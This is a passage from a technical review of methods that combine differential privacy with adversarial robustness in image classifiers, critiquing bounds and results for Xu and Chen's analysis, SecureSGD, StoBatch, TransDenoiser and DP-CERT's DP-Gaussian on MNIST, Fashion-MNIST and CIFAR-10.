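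Xu and Chen's central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, the length of a feature divided by ρC/B, the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the averaged gradient. Training may barely learn a short feature because it doesn't stand out from the noise. They prove upper and lower bounds on the clean test loss, and the part of each bound due to privacy grows as the ratio falls. In the upper bound, this part is also larger for features that appear in few examples and for those whose gradients are clipped most.

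For an attack of size s, measured in an Lp norm, they prove that the test loss is at most the upper bound on the clean loss plus a term of order

(TC/m + √(Td)·ρC/(Bm) + √d·κ) · s · d^(1−1/p),

where κ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and constant factors are left out. The first part comes from clipped gradients. Each of the T steps can move the weights by an amount proportional to C, and the bound allows all these movements to point in the same direction. The second part comes from the privacy noise, which grows only with √T because independent random steps partly cancel. Longer filters respond more strongly to a change in the image, so Xu and Chen conclude that privacy noise makes a network more vulnerable.

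They tested this with PGD attacks. On synthetic data, more privacy noise raised the loss under attack for some groups of examples. On MNIST, they trained a network at ε = 3 with C = 0.1 and shrank the digits by padding and resizing the images. At 75% padding, clean accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, while accuracy under an L∞ attack of size 4/255 fell from 95% to 1%. A vision transformer's accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 20%.

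Xu and Chen treat padding as a way to lower the feature-to-noise ratio, and the drop fits their theory. But they did not train a non-private network on the same padded images. A smaller digit has fewer pixels to distinguish it from other digits, which could make any network easier to attack. The results therefore show that small features are fragile in private networks, but not that privacy is the cause.

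On unpadded MNIST, the two groups' results agree closely. Xu and Chen's private network keeps 95% accuracy at an attack size of 4/255. Bu and Zhang's keeps 95.8% at ε = 2, and their ordinary network keeps 97.9%. The groups differ mainly in their theory and in the settings they studied.

### What the bound on the attacked loss proves

An upper bound on the loss can rise while the loss itself rises, stays the same or falls. Xu and Chen's lower bound covers only the clean loss. It also holds for the loss under attack, because an attack can't reduce the loss, but it doesn't show that privacy makes the attack more damaging.

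The noise that Xu and Chen blame also contributes little to the bound on the loss under attack. With typical values for a private MNIST run (12,000 steps, a batch size of 250, ρ = 1.3 and d = 784), the clipped-gradient part of the bound is about 750 times the noise part, so removing the noise would barely change the bound. Ordinary training would not necessarily have a smaller bound either, because the same proof would replace C with the length of the unclipped gradients, which may be greater.

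The stated bound also omits the learning rate λ. In the proof, λ multiplies both the clipped-gradient part and the noise part, so smaller steps reduce both. Bu and Zhang's robust and accurate settings at ε = 2 differ in λC by a factor of 26, so both parts of the bound would differ by that factor if the number of steps and ρ were the same. With λ included, the bound fits their observation that small steps make private models more robust.

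Finally, the bound depends on the length of the filters and ignores the margin. If every filter became ten times longer, an attack could change the scores ten times as much, but the gap between the scores would also be ten times larger. The predictions under attack would stay the same, unless the scaling affected the attacker's search. The cross-entropy loss could still rise sharply, because the network would be more confident when it was wrong. A higher loss under attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy under attack or a smaller radius.

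### Public pretraining and its limits

Pretraining on public data can reduce how much private training has to change the network. If a network already has useful features, a short run with small steps may be enough to train the last layer, and little noise builds up. Bu and Zhang's pretrained CIFAR-10 model had 68.9% accuracy at an attack size of 4/255, which is consistent with this explanation. Xu and Chen's convolutional network, trained privately on CIFAR-10 without pretraining, had 3% accuracy at the same attack size. The architectures and tuning also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining.

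Pretraining alone does not make a private model robust. The private model that kept only 0.16% accuracy at 4/255 used the same pretrained features as the robust one and differed only in the settings used to train its last layer. Bu and Zhang also trained all layers of two pretrained networks to recognise smiling faces in CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs. An L∞ attack of size 2/255 reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 1% with or without privacy. Under an L2 attack of size 0.25, the private versions kept between 47.0% and 57.4% accuracy, while the non-private one kept 66.9%. Bu and Zhang note that they did not search carefully for robust settings in this experiment.

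Xu and Chen considered public and private data with different features. In their model, the private features are the public ones rotated by some angle. A larger angle raises the loss at the start of private training. If that loss exceeds the loss of a randomly initialised network, pretraining can do more harm than good. The effect of the starting loss fades with more steps, but for a fixed privacy budget more steps require more noise.

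Xu and Chen tested this by pretraining on upright images and training privately on rotated ones. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 91% without rotation to 66% at 22.5 degrees and 37% at 67.5 degrees. On MNIST it fell only from 99% to 94%. These accuracies are for clean images, so they don't show how rotation affects robustness. Xu and Chen also report no results for a network trained from scratch on the rotated images, so their prediction that pretraining can do harm remains untested.

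### When both conclusions can hold

The linear illustration suggests when private training should help or hurt. If the noise left in the weights is much smaller in norm than the learned weights, it hardly changes the radius, and clipping may shift the boundary in a useful direction. Bu and Zhang analyse this case, since they fix the weights and ignore the noise. If the noise is at least as large as the learned weights, it shrinks the typical radius unless the margin grows too. Xu and Chen describe this case, although their bound doesn't prove that it occurs.

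For a model with d weights, the accumulated noise has a length of roughly λρC√(Td)/B if nothing pulls the weights back. Small steps, large batches, few trainable weights and a large privacy budget all reduce this length. Small steps also slow learning, so they work best when pretraining has already produced good features. Xu and Chen's conclusion is more likely to hold for private training from scratch with large steps and a small privacy budget.

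Neither analysis bounds the radius of a smoothed nonlinear network, and attack results cannot provide such a bound. On Fashion-MNIST, under an L2 attack of size 0.25, Bu and Zhang's private network at ε = 2 had 69.2% accuracy, while their non-private network had 57.4%. The attack tested only small changes to clean images, so this 12-point advantage may not hold under the much larger noise that smoothing adds.

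## Earlier methods that combined both guarantees: SecureSGD, StoBatch and TransDenoiser

Three methods published between 2019 and 2022 tried to obtain robustness certificates by building noise into private models, rather than relying on attacks. SecureSGD and StoBatch extend PixelDP. TransDenoiser puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier.

| Method | Noise behind the certificate | Source of privacy | Extra parts |
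|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSGD | Gaussian, on the first hidden layer | DP-SGD | A vector that spreads the noise unevenly, computed with a pretrained network |
| StoBatch | Laplace, on the pixels and the first hidden layer | Laplace noise in the images and the loss functions | An autoencoder, simplified loss functions and several attacks |
| TransDenoiser | Gaussian, on the pixels | The same input noise, plus gradient noise | A denoiser and a pretrained classifier |

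### SecureSGD and the heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism

PixelDP's test requires the top class's average score to exceed e^(2εᵣ) times the runner-up's by more than a small margin that depends on δᵣ. The parameters εᵣ and δᵣ measure sensitivity to the pixels, while ε and δ are still the privacy budget for the training data. PixelDP sets its noise level using the classical Gaussian mechanism, whose proof covers only εᵣ ≤ 1.

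Phan, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism*, removed this limit. Suppose that an attack of the size to be certified can change the noisy layer by at most Δ in L2 norm. For any εᵣ > 0, they proved that Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν on every component is enough if

ν ≥ Δ(√a + √(a + εᵣ)) / (√2·εᵣ), where a = ln(√(2/π)/δᵣ).

With Δ = 1 and δᵣ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ν ≈ 4.85 at εᵣ = 1, practically the same value as the classical formula gives. At εᵣ = 4, where the classical proof no longer applies, it gives 1.29.

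The higher εᵣ requires the top class to lead by a much larger factor, e^(2εᵣ), which is 7.4 at εᵣ = 1 and nearly 3,000 at εᵣ = 4. Sampling error makes such a lead hard to prove. With 2,000 noisy runs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, the bound that SecureSGD uses, adds about 0.027 to the runner-up's average score. Since scores cannot exceed 1, no image can then pass the test at an εᵣ above about 1.8.

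The second change lets the noise differ between components. In a layer with K components, component k receives noise of variance ν²Krₖ, where the shares rₖ sum to 1. To compensate, each component's change must be divided by √(Krₖ) before Δ is measured. With two components and shares of 0.8 and 0.2, a change of 1 counts as 0.79 in the first component and 1.58 in the second.

Redistributing the noise is the same as rescaling the components, adding equal noise and scaling them back, so any Gaussian mechanism can do it. That includes the analytic Gaussian mechanism, which needs less noise for the same guarantee. Phan and colleagues present redistribution as an advantage over the analytic mechanism, but they tested that mechanism only with equal noise.

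SecureSGD combines the new mechanism with DP-SGD in four steps.

1. A pretrained network measures how strongly each first-layer unit affects the loss, averaged over the training images. Units with more influence receive a larger share of the noise.
2. The algorithm draws noise with these shares and adds it to the first hidden layer.
3. DP-SGD trains the weights, with equal noise on every coordinate of the gradient.
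4. At prediction time, the network runs repeatedly with fresh noise in the first layer, and the certificate is the largest attack size that passes the test.

Wu and colleagues describe the uneven noise as noise on the gradient vector, but in the original algorithm it goes on the hidden layer.

Phan and colleagues' formula for the noise shares averages over the private images without adding noise. DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't cover this step, which weakens the overall privacy guarantee. They state that the shares carry no privacy risk because they serve only the certificate, but the deployed model also uses them. Computing the shares on public images would solve the problem.

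The certificate for convolutional layers is also doubtful because it uses the sensitivity of a single feature map, even though later layers combine all the maps. If all 32 first-layer maps in the MNIST network changed equally, the total L2 change would be √32 (about 5.7) times that of one map.

Finally, the printed algorithm draws the hidden-layer noise once, before training, and adds the same vector for every image at every step. This vector acts like a constant bias, which the network can learn to cancel. At prediction time the noise changes with every run, so the network is exposed to variation that was absent from its training, much like a DP-SGD network trained on clean images.

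### StoBatch: noise in the images and the loss

StoBatch adds privacy noise to the data and the loss functions instead of using DP-SGD. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2019) described it in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, which was published at a conference in 2020. They wanted to keep the privacy loss from growing with the number of training steps.

The first part of the network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. StoBatch replaces the autoencoder's reconstruction loss with a first-order Taylor polynomial. The training images affect this polynomial only through its coefficients, so adding noise to the coefficients, a technique called objective perturbation, can limit what the minimiser reveals about the images. The noise is Laplace with scale d(β + 2)/ε₁, where d is the number of inputs, β the number of hidden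 units and ε₁ the autoencoder's share of the privacy budget.

For the second part, the classifier, Phan and colleagues approximate the cross-entropy loss with a second-order polynomial and separate the terms that contain the true labels. Only those terms need new noise, because the rest of the loss uses data that the method has already perturbed.

Training uses fixed batches that never overlap, and Phan and colleagues argue that the privacy budget therefore doesn't accumulate over the steps. They create adversarial examples from the noisy images, using several attacks and a random perturbation size, and train on both. The attacks use the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so that they reveal nothing about the true labels.

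The privacy argument depends on the perturbed images being private, but the printed algorithm doesn't make them so. It draws one noise vector, divides it by the batch size and adds the result to every training image. This can hide one image's effect on the sum of a batch. But subtracting one perturbed image from another cancels the noise, so anyone who saw the perturbed set and knew one original image could recover all the others. The trained weights may reveal far less than the perturbed set, but the proof does not establish the stated ε.

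Drawing separate noise for each image would avoid the cancellation but require too much noise. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which run from −1 to 1 here, so replacing one image with another can change the pixel values by up to 1,568 in total. Hiding that change with the standard Laplace mechanism takes noise of scale 1,568/ε on every pixel, which would make the digit unrecognizable at any reasonable privacy budget.

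### Reused noise and the StoBatch certificate

The certificate works like PixelDP's, with noise on both the pixels and the first hidden layer. Suppose that, at the same εᵣ, the pixel noise alone would certify attacks of size s₁ and the hidden-layer noise alone attacks of size s₂. The combined certificate covers attacks of size

s₁s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

If s₁ and s₂ are both 0.4, this is only 0.2. The combined score is the product of two scores, which widens the top class's lead and allows a larger εᵣ. When the two noise sources give the same scores, the effects cancel and combining them gains nothing.

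The theorem also assumes that the mechanisms are independent, but a hidden layer's input already contains the noise added to the pixels. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues claim to give the first theory that soundly combines general noisy steps when later steps depend on earlier ones.

A more serious problem is the mismatch between training and prediction. Phan and colleagues found that a network trained with one fixed noise vector adapted to that particular draw and lost considerable accuracy when they drew fresh noise at prediction time, especially when a small ε₁ made the noise large. This supports the explanation that radii are small partly because networks never trained on varied noise.

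To fix this, they kept the training vector at prediction time and added fresh noise around it, at half the training scale on MNIST and a tenth on CIFAR-10. They say this affects neither guarantee. But a fixed vector gives no protection against an attacker, so the certified size should shrink in proportion to the fresh noise. The printed formula for the certified size still uses the full training noise. If the published results use that formula, the true sizes are half of those reported on MNIST and a tenth of those reported on CIFAR-10.

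The remedy also undermines privacy, because the deployed model has to contain the noise vector meant to hide the training images, and an adversary who can read the weights can also read that vector.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the SecureSGD experiments, accuracy on MNIST under L∞ attacks of size 0.1 was on average 10.7 points higher with SecureSGD than with plain DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was 3.8 points. Weakening the privacy guarantee raised SecureSGD's accuracy much more, by 29.7 points on MNIST when ε went from 0.2 to 2 and by 18.2 points on CIFAR-10 when ε went from 2 to 10.

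The StoBatch experiments compare certified accuracy directly. The next table shows their MNIST results at ε = 1, averaged over attacks. The L∞ sizes are for pixels between 0 and 1 and are half those printed in the paper.

| Method | Certified accuracy at size 0.025 | Certified accuracy at size 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| StoBatch | 84.3% | 72.4% |
| SecureSGD | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| SecureSGD with equal noise | 87.2% | 5.3% |
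| PixelDP, no training-data privacy | 94.2% | 9.1% |

StoBatch does slightly worse at the small size and much better at the large one. The uneven noise makes little difference to SecureSGD's certified accuracy at either size.

Phan and colleagues averaged their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2 over reported attack sizes from 0.05 to 0.5 and between 100 and 2,000 attack steps. StoBatch reached 45.3% accuracy under attack and 42.6% certified accuracy, compared with 29.1% and 19.6% for SecureSGD. On thirty classes of Tiny ImageNet at ε = 5, certified accuracy was 28.3% for StoBatch and 8.7% for SecureSGD.

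These figures measure something different from Cohen and colleagues' certified accuracy. A certificate around a clean image doesn't depend on which attack follows, but PixelDP's certified accuracy at size 0.3 was 9.1% under three iterative attacks and 77.5% under FGSM. The evaluation must therefore have certified images that an attack had already altered, so a stronger attack could lower these figures.

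The distance measures also differ. An L∞ certificate of size 0.3 covers every L2 change up to length 0.3. On MNIST it also covers a change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels, which has an L2 length of 8.4. Gaussian smoothing at σ = 1 with 10,000 samples cannot certify an L2 radius above 3.2, so StoBatch's 72.4% would be remarkable if the certificate held. Given the doubts about StoBatch's noise scale, it is safer to treat the figure as evidence that adversarial training improved resistance to the attacks tested.

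### Denoised smoothing and TransDenoiser

Smoothing needs a base classifier that recognises noisy images, but the classifier doesn't have to learn this itself. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one, in front of any pretrained classifier. The two together form a new base classifier:

f(x + η) = classifier(denoiser(x + η)).

The radius is still σΦ⁻¹(pA), and a good denoiser raises pA by giving the classifier images close to the clean ones it was trained on. The classifier's weights stay the same, so the method also works with a commercial classifier that users can reach only through an online service.

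A denoiser trained on private images can reveal them through its weights, even if the classifier was trained only on public data. TransDenoiser addresses this case. Tang (2021), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy and Adversarial Robustness*, presents it as a way to save privacy budget by using all the randomness in training. Smoothing already requires noise on the input, and TransDenoiser counts this noise towards privacy, so DP-SGD can add less.

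Noise added to the input of a linear unit can become noise in its gradient. Suppose the unit predicts w·x and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for the weight wₖ is exₖ, where e is the error. Adding noise ηₖ with standard deviation σ to the input changes the gradient to e(xₖ + ηₖ), if the small change in e is ignored, so the gradient noise has standard deviation |e|σ. Units that read the same pixel share the same ηₖ, so their gradient noise is correlated. Ordinary DP-SGD analysis assumes independent noise of equal size, so TransDenoiser needs the multivariate Gaussian mechanism instead. Wu and colleagues report that this mechanism gives the same privacy guarantee with less added noise.

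How much input noise can reduce the noise added to gradients depends on how well it hides each image's contribution. A digit image of length 10 with error e contributes a gradient of length 10|e|, but at σ = 0.5 its own input noise has a standard deviation of 0.5|e| in any direction. It would take 400 images with equally large errors to raise the combined noise to 10|e|. If the model has already learned the other images in the batch well, their errors are close to zero and they add almost no noise. Differential privacy has to hold in that case too, so a proof can count only the amount of input noise that is guaranteed in every batch.

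### Denoisers trained on public images

Large diffusion models have made the custom denoiser less necessary. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, and their training covers a wide range of noise levels. At each level, the model receives a clean image multiplied by √α, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 − α. Multiplying a smoothed input by √α produces exactly this mixture when

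(1 − α)/α = σ²,

provided that the pixel scales match. The model can then estimate the clean image in one step and pass it to the classifier.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, 2023) reports 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, using a pretrained diffusion model and a standard classifier without retraining either. This was 30 percentage points higher than denoised smoothing and 14 points higher than the best earlier result. Fu and Wang (2024) criticise custom-trained denoisers as inefficient and suboptimal.

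A denoised image still differs from a natural one, because the denoiser must blur any fine texture the noise has destroyed or generate a plausible replacement. The classifier's inputs therefore follow a different distribution from its training images, a problem called covariate shift. Training the classifier further on denoised images can reduce this shift, but if those images come from the private dataset, that training must also satisfy differential privacy.

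A denoiser trained only on public images does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because its weights do not depend on the private data. Placing it in front of a classifier trained with DP-SGD is therefore post-processing, like the smoothing itself. This holds only if the public and private images are separate. For a private CIFAR-10 model, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 would not qualify, because it could have memorised the images that need protection. Choosing the denoiser by testing it on the private images would also weaken the guarantee, as would choosing σ that way.

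Public denoisers could also help isolate the effect of privacy on certified radii. Wu and colleagues' two CIFAR-10 baselines both had radii close to zero. Putting the same denoiser in front of each network would help it handle noisy images without changing its weights. If the private network's radii remained much smaller, private training would be the likely cause. If both networks gained large and similar radii, difficulty with noisy images would explain most of the original near-zero results. The outcome might differ for medical scans or other images that look very different from the denoiser's training data.

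### Training cost, code and publication

StoBatch takes a lot of computation to train. Its heaviest CIFAR-10 experiment used 200 attack steps for each adversarial training example and 600 passes over the data. Phan and colleagues estimate that this run would take more than 30 days if it processed one batch at a time. Their distributed version took about 3 days on four graphics cards. Certification needs another 2,000 runs per image on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. A diffusion denoiser avoids retraining but adds computation at prediction, since every noisy copy has to pass through a large generative model before it reaches the classifier.

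Wu and colleagues object that these methods either add trainable components or are hard to combine with newer forms of adversarial training. They found the extra components unnecessary. On CIFAR-10, their simpler method, DP-CERT, reached up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the leading earlier method at the same privacy guarantee.

SecureSGD appeared at IJCAI in 2019 and StoBatch at ICML in 2020. TransDenoiser is available in Tang's doctoral dissertation at Emory University, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 paper on it, *Two Birds, One Stone*. The SecureSGD and StoBatch papers both link to public TensorFlow code. StoBatch's loss approximation follows TensorFlow 1.4, released in 2017, so running it today probably requires an old software environment or porting the code. Anyone who runs it should check how the code draws its noise before relying on the stated ε or the certificates.

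## Training on noisy copies of each example within DP-SGD

DP-Gaussian, the simplest version of DP-CERT, runs DP-SGD on each training image and a few copies of it with added Gaussian noise. It needs no autoencoder or denoiser. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, DP-Gaussian raised the ACR from 0.023 to 0.246 at the same stated privacy budget, while PSAC's change to the clipping rule did not raise the ACR in this setting. The copies create a privacy problem, though, because each one contains information about the original image.

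### Why the copies must share one clipping bound

Suppose DP-SGD trains on an image and K noisy copies of it, clips each of the K + 1 gradients to norm at most C, and adds them up. One person's image can then move the sum by up to (K + 1)C. With C = 0.1 and K = 2, three gradients of norm 2, 3 and 4 that point in the same direction are each clipped to norm 0.1, so together they add a vector of norm 0.3.

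If the noise still has standard deviation ρC, it is too small to hide that contribution. With ρ = 1 and a step that uses every training image, an attacker who knows all the other images and accepts false alarms 5% of the time would detect a contribution of 0.1 about 26% of the time and a contribution of 0.3 about 91% of the time.

Storing the noisy copies as separate training images weakens the privacy guarantee for the original image, because the guarantee then covers only one copy at a time. For a group of three copies, the standard bound turns ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ into ε = 9 and δ ≈ 0.004. At ε = 9, the image could make an outcome up to about 8,100 times as probable, compared with about 20 times at ε = 3.

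De, Berrada and colleagues solved this problem in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) with augmentation multiplicity, which averages the gradients of all the copies before clipping. In the example, the average has norm 3, and clipping shortens it to 0.1. The image moves the sum by at most C regardless of the number of copies, so the usual privacy analysis applies and the copies use no extra privacy budget.

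De and colleagues aimed to improve clean accuracy rather than certified radii. They combined augmentation multiplicity with several other changes, including large batches, different normalisation layers and averaging the weights during training. Together, these changes raised the best private accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra data from 71.7% to 81.4%, at an ε of about 8.

Clipping each copy's gradient before averaging would also keep the image's contribution within C. But averaging first requires only one gradient per image, that of the average loss, and it preserves more of what the copies' gradients have in common. Suppose that each copy's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 2 that depends on that copy's noise, all at right angles to one another. If DP-SGD clips three such gradients to C = 0.1 and then averages them, the shared part has length 0.045. If it averages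 them first, the noise-dependent parts partly cancel, and the shared part has length 0.065 after clipping. With nine copies it would be 0.083, so each additional copy helps less.

### The DP-Gaussian update

Wu and colleagues took over augmentation multiplicity and used Gaussian noise as the alteration. Write θₜ for the weights at step t, λₜ for the learning rate, Bₜ for the batch and |Bₜ| for the number of images in it. The update is

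θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (λₜ/|Bₜ|) · [ Σᵢ clip_C( (1/(K + 1)) Σⱼ ∇L(θₜ; xᵢʲ, yᵢ) ) + ρC·ξ ],

where i runs over the images in the batch and j from 0 to K. The term xᵢ⁰ is the original image, and every other xᵢʲ is xᵢ + ηⱼ with ηⱼ drawn from N(0, σ²I). All the copies keep the label yᵢ. The function clip_C shortens a vector to length C if it is longer, and ξ is a standard Gaussian vector with one coordinate for each weight.

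With the pixel noise ηⱼ added, the network trains on the kind of image that smoothing will later produce, while the gradient noise ρC·ξ protects the training data. DP-Gaussian draws new pixel noise every time an image enters a batch, which prevents the network from adapting to one particular draw. StoBatch networks adapted in this way because they were trained with a fixed noise vector.

The pixel noise might add some privacy, as TransDenoiser assumes. Wu and colleagues do not count it toward their privacy guarantee, because that would require limiting the norm of each image beforehand, which lowers performance, and because the original image also enters the update without pixel noise.

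### Results on the three datasets

Wu and colleagues trained a separate DP-Gaussian network for each σ and certified it at that same σ. They used K = 2 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and K = 1 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the accuracies of these networks, in percent, with those of networks trained by DP-SGD on clean images. Both methods have a stated privacy budget of ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Dataset | σ | Clean accuracy, DP-SGD | Clean accuracy, DP-Gaussian | ACR, DP-SGD | ACR, DP-Gaussian | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25, DP-SGD | Certified accuracy at r = 0.25, DP-Gaussian |
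|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 98.13 | 98.13 | 0.606 | 0.735 | 88.3 | 95.7 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 98.13 | 97.74 | 0.344 | 1.246 | 50.0 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | 1 | 98.13 | 96.33 | 0.260 | 1.262 | 10.4 | 85.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 85.87 | 84.76 | 0.343 | 0.545 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 85.87 | 82.42 | 0.309 | 0.879 | 29.8 | 73.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 85.87 | 80.96 | 0.338 | 1.101 | 13.5 | 65.4 |
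| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 89.74 | 87.61 | 0.023 | 0.246 | 3.3 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 89.74 | 87.48 | 0.057 | 0.288 | 9.8 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 89.74 | 88.55 | 0.029 | 0.299 | 5.9 | 25.4 |

DP-Gaussian has a larger ACR than both DP-SGD and the non-private network trained on clean images in all nine settings. It clips gradients and adds noise to them just as DP-SGD does, so the lack of noisy training images is much of the reason DP-SGD's certified radii are small.

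Training on noisy copies lowers clean accuracy modestly. The largest drop is 4.9 points, from 85.87% to 80.96%, on Fashion-MNIST at σ = 1. On MNIST the drop ranges from zero at σ = 0.25 to 1.8 points at σ = 1, and on CIFAR-10 it ranges from 1.2 to 2.3 points. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the most noise had the smallest drop, the reverse of the pattern on the other two datasets, but this may be chance because there was only one run per setting.

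CIFAR-10 remains difficult for DP-Gaussian, which at σ = 0.25 classifies 87.6% of clean images correctly but certifies fewer than half of those at a radius of 0.25. At σ = 1, its ACR of 0.299 is slightly below the 0.32 of a classifier that always returns one class. The network certifies 25.4% of images at r = 0.25, compared with 10% for the constant classifier, so it does use the images. But most of its radii must be far below the maximum certifiable radius.

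On MNIST, the number of samples limits the radii at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.25, the images that DP-Gaussian certifies at r = 0.25 have an average radius of about 0.76, close to the ceiling of 0.80. At σ = 0.5, the most common radius is the ceiling itself, 1.6. The network classifies practically all 10,000 noisy copies of those images correctly, so a larger sample would certify a larger radius without any change to the network. At σ = 1, the ceiling doubles to 3.2, but the ACR rises only from 1.246 to 1.262. Noise now limits the network's accuracy, and certified accuracy at r = 0.25 falls by 9 points. For small attacks on MNIST, σ = 0.5 is therefore a better choice than σ = 1.

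DP-Gaussian also made the networks less sensitive near clean images. Wu and colleagues found that fewer MNIST test images had a large input gradient norm, Hessian norm or local Lipschitz constant under DP-Gaussian than under DP-SGD or PSAC. DP-Gaussian kept the ordinary clipping rule, so a network can become less sensitive on these images even if clipping still weakens the influence of hard examples.

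### How many copies are needed

Each additional copy requires another pass through the network, so training processes three versions of each image at every step with K = 2 and nine with K = 8. Wu and colleagues tested K = 2, 4, 6 and 8 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at all three noise levels and found that certified accuracy improved little beyond K = 2.

They also trained networks on a single noisy copy of each image in place of the original, a setting their plots label as zero augmentations. These networks did nearly as well as those trained on more copies. This setting differs from DP-SGD on clean images, which uses no noisy copies and gives much smaller radii.

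With one noisy copy and no original, the privacy problem disappears because each image again supplies one gradient, which clipping limits to C without any averaging. The computation is the same as in plain DP-SGD, apart from drawing the pixel noise. The essential change is therefore to train on noisy images, and augmentation multiplicity is optional. Wu and colleagues report that keeping the original improves robust accuracy, but the test of K suggests that this benefit is small on the two easier datasets.

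One noisy copy per step can suffice because the noise changes each time, so an image that enters ten batches supplies ten different copies over the run. More steps would also supply more copies, but every step uses privacy budget, while extra copies within a step use only computing time. Extra copies might therefore matter more in short runs. The CIFAR-10 training was short, at ten passes over the data, and Wu and colleagues did not report testing different values of K there.

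### What privacy still costs after noise training

Wu and colleagues did not train a non-private network on noisy images, but their figures can be used to estimate the most that privacy could still lower DP-Gaussian's results. A non-private network is unlikely to classify more images correctly under noise than the ordinary network classifies without noise. If it classified that many correctly, each with a certified radius at the ceiling, its ACR would be the ordinary network's clean accuracy times the ceiling. The next table gives that value, the share of it that DP-Gaussian reached, and the gap between the ordinary network's clean accuracy and DP-Gaussian's certified accuracy at r = 0.25.

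| Dataset | σ | Highest plausible ACR | Share reached by DP-Gaussian | Gap in certified accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0.79 | 93% | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 1.59 | 79% | 4.4 |
| MNIST | 1 | 3.17 | 40% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 0.71 | 76% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 | 1.43 | 62% | 16.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 2.86 | 39% | 23.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 32% | 53.0 |
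| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 19% | 59.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3.03 | 10% | 69.4 |

The gap is an upper bound on the certified accuracy still lost to privacy. The actual loss is smaller because heavy noise also makes images harder for a non-private network to classify. On MNIST at the two lower noise levels, privacy lowers certified accuracy at this radius by at most about 4 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the bound is between 13 and 24 points. On CIFAR-10, the bound is too loose to show whether privacy has very little effect or is the main remaining obstacle.

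Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet network offers a rough comparison for CIFAR-10. It trained on noisy images without privacy, and at σ = 0.25 it certified 49% of the test images at a radius of 0.5, nearly three quarters of the 67% that it classified correctly. DP-Gaussian's CIFAR-10 network certified 41.8% at half that radius, less than half of its clean accuracy. A substantial cost of privacy would explain this difference, but so would several other things:

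- ImageNet photographs are larger, so a network can average the noise over more pixels. They also fall into a thousand classes instead of ten, which makes the task harder.
- Cohen and colleagues trained their network on noisy images for the main task. The private network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and then had ten passes over CIFAR-10 in which to learn about noise.
- The 67% is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and the private network's 87.6% is its accuracy without smoothing.

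The difference in the number of samples matters less. To certify a radius of 0.25 at σ = 0.25, the right class needs about 85.3% of the votes with 10,000 samples and about 84.5% with the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues used. Only images whose vote share falls between these two figures would gain a certificate from the larger sample. The sample size has a much greater effect near the maximum certifiable radius, and therefore on the MNIST results.

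Private training probably does hurt performance on CIFAR-10. Even on clean images, DP-SGD was 5.1 points less accurate than ordinary training. Recognising very noisy images requires a larger change to the pretrained network, and the private run has to make that change with clipped, noisy gradients in a limited number of steps. Pretraining on noisy public photographs could make part of the change in advance without using any of the privacy budget. Testing this would also help show whether private training or the short exposure to noise keeps the radii small.

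### The comparison with SecureSGD, StoBatch and TransDenoiser

Wu and colleagues also compared DP-CERT with the three earlier methods on CIFAR-10. They took the earlier methods' results from the 2022 TransDenoiser paper instead of running the methods themselves, and ran DP-CERT in the setting described in that paper. The existing code for the earlier methods was complicated and did not work with PyTorch, which they used.

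All four versions of DP-CERT had higher certified accuracy than TransDenoiser, the strongest of the three. Wu and colleagues report "up to a 2.5× increase" in certified accuracy in their abstract, but in the text they describe the best version as "over 250% better" than TransDenoiser at a radius of 0.7, which would mean over 3.5 times its accuracy. The abstract may be worded loosely, since the plot shows relative improvement in percent, as the text does, but the abstract's lower figure is safer to quote.

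A relative improvement is also a poor guide to how many more images gain a certificate. Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so a small absolute difference at r = 0.7 can be a large relative improvement. At the smaller radius of 0.25, DP-Gaussian's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 25% and 42%.

The networks differ as well. TransDenoiser fine-tunes VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, and adds a diffusion model as a denoiser, while DP-CERT fine-tunes CrossViT-Tiny, a transformer from 2021. Wu and colleagues present their network's smaller size as a handicap that DP-CERT overcame. But a newer network may have learned better features from ImageNet, and a smaller one may even be an advantage in private training, because the norm of the gradient noise grows with the number of weights. De and colleagues dispute that this makes large networks unsuitable, and their own large networks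 did well after careful tuning. Size alone therefore doesn't show which method had the better starting point, and a fair comparison would require fine-tuning the same pretrained network with both methods.

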